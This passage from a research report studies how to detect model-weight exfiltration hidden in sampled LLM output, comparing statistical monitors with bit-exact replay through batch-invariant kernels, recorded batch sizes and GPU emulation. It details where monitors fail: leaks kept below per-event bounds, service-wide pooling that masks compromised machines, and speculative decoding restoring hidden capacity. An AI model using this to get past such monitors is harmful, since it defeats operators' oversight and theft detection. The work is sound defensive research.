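| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor worked on the two dense models at higher rates and failed almost completely on the two mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts models produce more honest mismatches at wide margins, which raises the bounds and makes tampering harder to detect. The group with the narrowest margins appears to contain at most 2% of tokens. Even if 40% of those tokens mismatched, they would account for only 0.8 percentage points of Qwen3-30B-A3B's overall mismatch rate of 1.65%, so more than half of its mismatches would be at wider margins.

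Watching for longer won't necessarily help. If hidden data leaves every event's rate below its bound, the evidence never builds up, and an attacker can continue at the same rate indefinitely. At 0.03 bits per token, an accomplice who received all of a service's 250 billion tokens a day would have a 60-gigabyte model in about two months. More calibration data would lower the bounds towards the true honest rates, but it can't reduce the honest noise. The published tests don't show whether loose bounds or honest noise was the main obstacle for the mixture-of-experts models.

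The difference between the two attackers gives companies a strong reason to keep the seed away from the inference server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention that a company could do this by running the sampler on an isolated system or by revealing each random draw only after the server has committed itself. They don't assume that a seed stored on the server would stay secret if an attacker controlled the whole machine.

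### Honest streams and the three-tier rule

The monitor raised no alarm on any honest stream. With the 250 honest responses in their original order, the evidence never rose above about 1.2 on any model, far below the threshold of 200.

The three-tier rule of Rinberg and colleagues did much worse. When set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, it flagged at least 98.4% of honest streams for every model, but never flagged the attacker without the seed. For Llama-3.2-3B, it flagged the attacker with the seed less often than the honest server.

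Very few bad tokens can produce this result. A figure of 98.4% implies that only about four of the 250 honest Llama responses contained a dangerous token. If each contained one, that is four in 52,367 tokens, or 0.008%, close to the 0.01% that Rinberg and colleagues appear to report. Their rule performed about as well per token as they had claimed, but it still raised an alarm in almost every honest stream.

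The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who left the pooling rule to each company and never proposed an alarm at the first dangerous token. A company could instead use their token scores in an e-process, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues plan to build an e-process directly on the fixed-seed likelihood. Such an e-process might detect slower leaks than the seven yes-or-no events do, because it would use how unlikely each token was.

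### What the tests leave out

The 1,000 streams for each setting all reuse the same 250 responses, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be. Resampling shows that the result doesn't depend on the order of those responses, but it can't reveal a rare kind of honest response that is missing from the 250. An experiment of this size couldn't establish the 1% limit on false alarms, which comes from the mathematics and its assumptions.

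The server also handled one request at a time. If a busy service produces more honest mismatches at wide margins, calibration will give higher bounds and leaks will be harder to detect, perhaps even on the dense models.

The guarantee also depends on the server being clean during calibration and on the serving stack and mix of prompts staying the same afterwards. A new GPU type could trigger false alarms until the company recalibrated. A change in prompts, including a deliberate one by an accomplice, could also trigger false alarms, or it could lower the honest rate and leave more room for hidden data under the old bounds.

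The choice of pool matters here too, because every response in the attack streams carried hidden data. Suppose a company ran one monitor for its whole service and 1% of its machines were compromised. An event that honest responses never trigger would occur in at most about 1% of the responses, well below the 5.6% bound, so the monitor would almost certainly not raise an alarm. A separate monitor on each machine would measure the event at its full rate, but each machine would need its own supply of replayed responses.

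## Making inference repeatable instead of modelling its noise

Even with a separate monitor for each machine, honest noise can hide a slow leak, as it did on both mixture-of-experts models. A defender could instead try to remove the noise. If honest servers always returned exactly what the replay predicts, only one token would be admissible at each position. A checked response could then carry no hidden data, and a single mismatch would prove that something had gone wrong.

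The defender would also need fewer checks. Finding a subtle leak on one of 10,000 machines took 4.6 million replays a day in the earlier example. If a single affected response were enough proof, replaying a random sample of 46,000 responses would give a 99% chance of catching the leak.

### Deterministic and invariant

A computation is deterministic if repeating it with the same inputs, in the same batch, gives the same bits. It is batch-invariant if a request's result also stays the same when the rest of the batch changes.

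Many kernels are deterministic, though not batch-invariant. They split a sum in a way that depends on the batch size but is always the same for a given size.

Anyone who knows the batch size can predict the noise it causes. A defender can therefore remove this noise by using kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, or by recording the batch and recreating it. Neither method works for kernels that add numbers in whatever order the cores finish.

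### Kernels that ignore the batch

The replacement kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, which made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical, fix the order of addition in three operations, including normalisation and matrix multiplication. For normalisation, one core handles a whole row, even if other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab uses one kernel configuration for every batch size, which made multiplication about 20% slower than with Nvidia's library.

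Attention is harder to make repeatable. When a server generates text, each request has one new token and perhaps thousands of stored ones, so a kernel that never splits the sum leaves most of the GPU unused. Ordinary kernels choose the number of parts to suit the load, so they might split 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 at one moment and two parts of 500 at another. The lab's kernel fixes the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

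The lab also places stored and new tokens together in memory before attention begins, so generation and prefill add numbers in the same order. A verifier can then replay a response in one fast prefill pass and still expect identical bits.

All this makes the server slower. The lab and LMSYS, which built a deterministic mode for SGLang, both measured the cost with Qwen3-8B on a single GPU:

| Test | Extra time |
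|---|---|
| vLLM with the lab's first version | 112% (26 to 55 seconds) |
| vLLM with improved attention | 62% (26 to 42 seconds) |
| SGLang, six workloads on its two faster attention backends | 24% to 46%, average 34% |

When LMSYS released deterministic mode in September 2025, it recommended using it mainly for debugging and hoped to reduce the gap to under 20%. In sets of 50 trials, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs where there should have been one, while deterministic mode always produced one. The first release supported only dense models, split across at most two GPUs.

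vLLM now supports more models and hardware. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta but runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. An earlier version of the same page required an H100 or newer. The developers have tested it on dozens of models, including mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They warn that it may reduce speed but give no figure.

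vLLM's *Reproducibility* adds that results match only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Batch invariance therefore does nothing about the differences between an A100 and an H200. A defender should also test the feature on their own machines before relying on it. When Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first version, none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model that the developers had used, and vLLM has changed a good deal since.

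### Recording the batch instead

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recreates the conditions in which the kernels ran, without changing the kernels. Cankaya presented the paper at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented Nvidia GPUs, typically with prompts of about 10,000 tokens, and compared the models' internal numbers or output probabilities between runs. With the same setup and batch size, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except for some models compressed to integer formats. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with one kernel but not with another, in which the GPU's cores add to a shared total in an unpredictable order.

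For an exact replay, the company has to record five things besides the seed and the sampling settings:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed format that the server uses
- how the company divides the model among GPUs, for prefill and for generation
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If a server mixes prefill and generation in the same batch, the record must also include each request's phase and length.

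Cankaya considers an inspected party that reports these facts about itself, for instance under a treaty between rival countries. When the concern is weight theft, the batch size should come from a scheduler that the attacker doesn't control. If a compromised server could report any batch size, it would regain some choice at near-ties, though no more than the variation that changing batches already cause on honest servers.

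The verifier also can't rely on prefill to check responses quickly. In a test on an A100, Cankaya could not tell from a prefill replay which batch size the server had used during generation. The verifier therefore has to go through the response token by token, in a batch of the right size. If it checks one response in 1,000 and has to fill the other 63 places in the batch with unneeded text, it uses at most about 6.4% of the computing that serves the customers. By comparison, SGLang's deterministic mode added 34% to the time for all inference.

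That advantage may not last. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's April 2026 technical report on its V4 models, in which the company claims that its batch-invariant kernels add little overhead overall and almost none during generation. This is the developer's own claim, but it covers complete large mixture-of-experts models. If it holds up, a company could have batch invariance without the record or the slow replay.

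### Which changes of setup matter

Cankaya first listed the effects of different changes in a post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance*, and the paper refines the list:

| Change | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same type | none |
| H100 to H200 | none |
| A100 to A40, L40S, H100 or H200 | different |
| Whole layers on separate GPUs | none |
| Each layer split across GPUs | different |
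| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 | none |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 on an A100 | internal values differ by 1% to 5% |
| Different attention software | different |
| Batch size during prefill | none above about 4,000 tokens, often different below |
| Batch size during generation | usually different |
| The text of other requests in the batch | none |

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. According to the post, batch size never mattered in prefill, but the paper limits this claim to long texts. The GPU comparisons used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a 1,134-token prompt.

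The table explains some of the trouble Karvonen and colleagues had with their honest pool. An H200 can reproduce an H100's results exactly, but not an A100's, because the A100's circuits add numbers in different groups. Recording the batch size does little to help a verifier with the wrong GPU. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, using the wrong batch size multiplied the difference caused by the hardware by only 1.08 in prefill and 1.03 in generation. Changing the attention software multiplied it by 10.5 and 5, respectively.

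The last row has exceptions. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests on embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. With one 8-bit format, a text's values changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other texts in the batch, because that format sets one scale for the whole batch. Mixture-of-experts models could be another exception, since the other requests affect how many tokens each expert processes. Recording whole batches, which Cankaya offers as an alternative to recording their size, would cover both.

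### Imitating one GPU on another machine

A verifier without the right GPU can imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding step of an Nvidia GPU.

The lowest level is the circuit that multiplies matrices. On an A100, it adds eight products at a time to a running total. It aligns the numbers with the largest, keeps a window of 26 bits and drops the rest. The program reproduces these steps with integer arithmetic. For functions such as exponentials, GPUs use built-in approximations that differ slightly from the standard result. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the hardware and saved the answers, which take up four gigabytes for one function. The program also has to combine partial results in the same order as the software. Nvidia's matrix library chooses among many kernels by a rule that Cankaya couldn't work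 out, so the program looks up the choice in a catalogue made once for each type of GPU.

The program reproduced Qwen3-4B's feed-forward blocks exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For an attention block on an A100, it matched all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token text. An exact match requires the right kernel. On an L40 with 256 tokens, two Nvidia libraries produced different results for 71% of the values at one stage of the same calculation.

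*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces Nvidia matrix multiplications on a CPU without loss of precision, so the idea doesn't depend on one person's program.

Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day, of 6,000 tokens each, would take about three server processors for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating the rounding would raise this at least tenfold, to about 30. The most demanding case in the paper, 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens, would take 275 processors before that increase. This figure leaves out the 60% utilisation used in the smaller estimate. Including it gives about 460 processors, or 4,600 after the tenfold increase, well above the "tens to hundreds" in the main text.

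The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models. An extension looks feasible, because repeated runs of several such models matched on real GPUs and Cankaya found no new kind of arithmetic in the code of one of them. The program covers only Nvidia hardware, and on an H100 it fails for some very short texts because Nvidia uses an undocumented kernel for them. The reported tests also appear to process whole texts at once, as in prefill, but a verifier would need to reproduce generation.

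### A fixed rule for near-ties

A defender may not need exact arithmetic, since rounding changes the output only when the top tokens are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues propose a fixed rule for choosing among near-tied tokens. In a simple version, whenever the two highest totals are within 0.01 of each other, the server picks whichever of the two tokens comes first in the vocabulary.

Suppose "late" comes before "full" in the vocabulary, and "full" leads by 0.002 on one machine while "late" leads by 0.001 on another. Without the rule the machines disagree, and with it both pick "late". But if "full" leads by 0.0099 on one machine and 0.0101 on the other, only the first lead is small enough to count as a near-tie, so the first machine picks "late" and the second picks "full". For two tokens, the rule amounts to adding 0.01 to the total for "late". This moves the point at which honest machines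 disagree, but the totals will fall near the new point about as often as the old one. Rounding the logits more coarsely has the same weakness. Fewer logits differ between machines, but each difference is larger.

A rule could work if it sent near-ties to a slower calculation that always gives the same answer. The exact cut-off would then matter little, because rounding could not reverse a lead just above it, so both calculations would pick the same token. With a cut-off of 0.1, the earlier estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B implies that about 1.5% of tokens, or seven or eight in a 500-token response, would need the slower calculation. That calculation would also have to reprocess the earlier text, because the stored results already contain rounding noise. A cut-off of 0.1 would be far too small for the A100 in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, where one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 4.

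### Speculative decoding

Some methods of speculative decoding give an honest server more possible outputs even if its arithmetic is exact. In the most common method, a small draft model proposes a word. The server accepts it with a probability equal to the large model's probability for that word divided by the draft model's, or always if the large model's is higher. In the train example, the large model's probabilities might be 66.5% for "late", 24.5% for "full" and 9% for "early", while the draft model's are 50%, 40% and 10%. The server would then always accept "late", accept "full" 61% of the time and accept "early" 90% of the time. After a rejection, it draws from the words that the draft model proposes too rarely, in this case only "late".

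The three words still appear 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time, so customers get the large model's distribution. But the word at each position now depends on what the draft model proposed. A verifier that replays only the large model can't rule out any of the three, so the limit on hidden data returns to the ordinary entropy of 1.20 bits. Replaying the draft model as well would narrow the choice again, but the verifier would have to allow for rounding noise in both models.

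Looser methods accept any proposal to which the large model assigns a high enough probability. These also change the distribution, and they give the draft model even more influence on the text. A stricter method accepts a proposal only if it is the token that the large model would sample with the given seed. The text is then the same as without a draft model, so the verifier can ignore the drafts.

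Even that method needs batch-invariant kernels, because the large model checks several proposed tokens in one step. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares text generated at temperature zero with and without drafts. The large model processes four tokens per step with drafts and one without them. With batch invariance switched on, the outputs should be identical, but the test sometimes fails on L4 GPUs. The developers suspected either a scheduling bug or a failure of batch invariance. vLLM's tracking issue, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), lists support for speculative decoding as "nice to have" but possibly hard. The list may be out of date, since it also includes AMD support, which the documentation now describes as available.

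### Exactness or tolerance

Cankaya argues for exactness mainly because statistical methods can limit a hidden channel but can't close it. An exact check also removes most of the need for noise models, thresholds and calibration data.

Karvonen and colleagues agree that verification becomes simple when the model, software and hardware are fixed and the kernels are batch-invariant, but they expect statistical methods to remain necessary because real services mix GPU types, inference software and custom kernels. Customers who compare several providers can't make them all use the same setup. Exactness is also easy to lose. vLLM's developers made training and inference software match bit for bit, but warn in *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* that any slight change to either copy of the model code would break the match.

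Rinberg and colleagues favour tolerance for security reasons. They want the verifier to run on isolated hardware and software that the company can choose for safety, while the inference servers use whatever is fastest. An exact verifier has to copy the fast system closely, so a flaw in that system could affect both. Cankaya suggests a way round this in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use by turning noise*. A trusted but inexact machine first screens the logged inputs. A second machine, which matches the server but need not be trusted, then generates the response from those inputs alone, and a device on the network compares it with the original. The second machine never sees the original response, so it can't copy it.

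The case for exact checks is stronger when a company is guarding against weight theft than when customers are auditing a provider, because the company controls the servers, the log and the verifier. It can make inference repeatable on one serving stack at a time. Suppose it checks 90% of its traffic exactly and the rest statistically, with the earlier limit of 0.08 bits of hidden data per token. An attacker who avoids the exact checks can use only a tenth of the traffic, so stealing a one-terabyte model takes at least 4,000 days instead of 400. The remaining servers still need a noise model, because an informed attacker would use them.

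An unrecorded software update could bring back honest mismatches that look like an attack. Cankaya suggests that the server save a hash of the model's internal values at the end of a long text. This hash changes if almost any earlier step differs. After an unrecorded update that affects the arithmetic, the hashes would fail to match on nearly every response, even when all the tokens match. Like activation fingerprints, the hashes don't test the sampler, so a token mismatch with a valid hash points to a problem in how the tokens were chosen and deserves the most urgent investigation.
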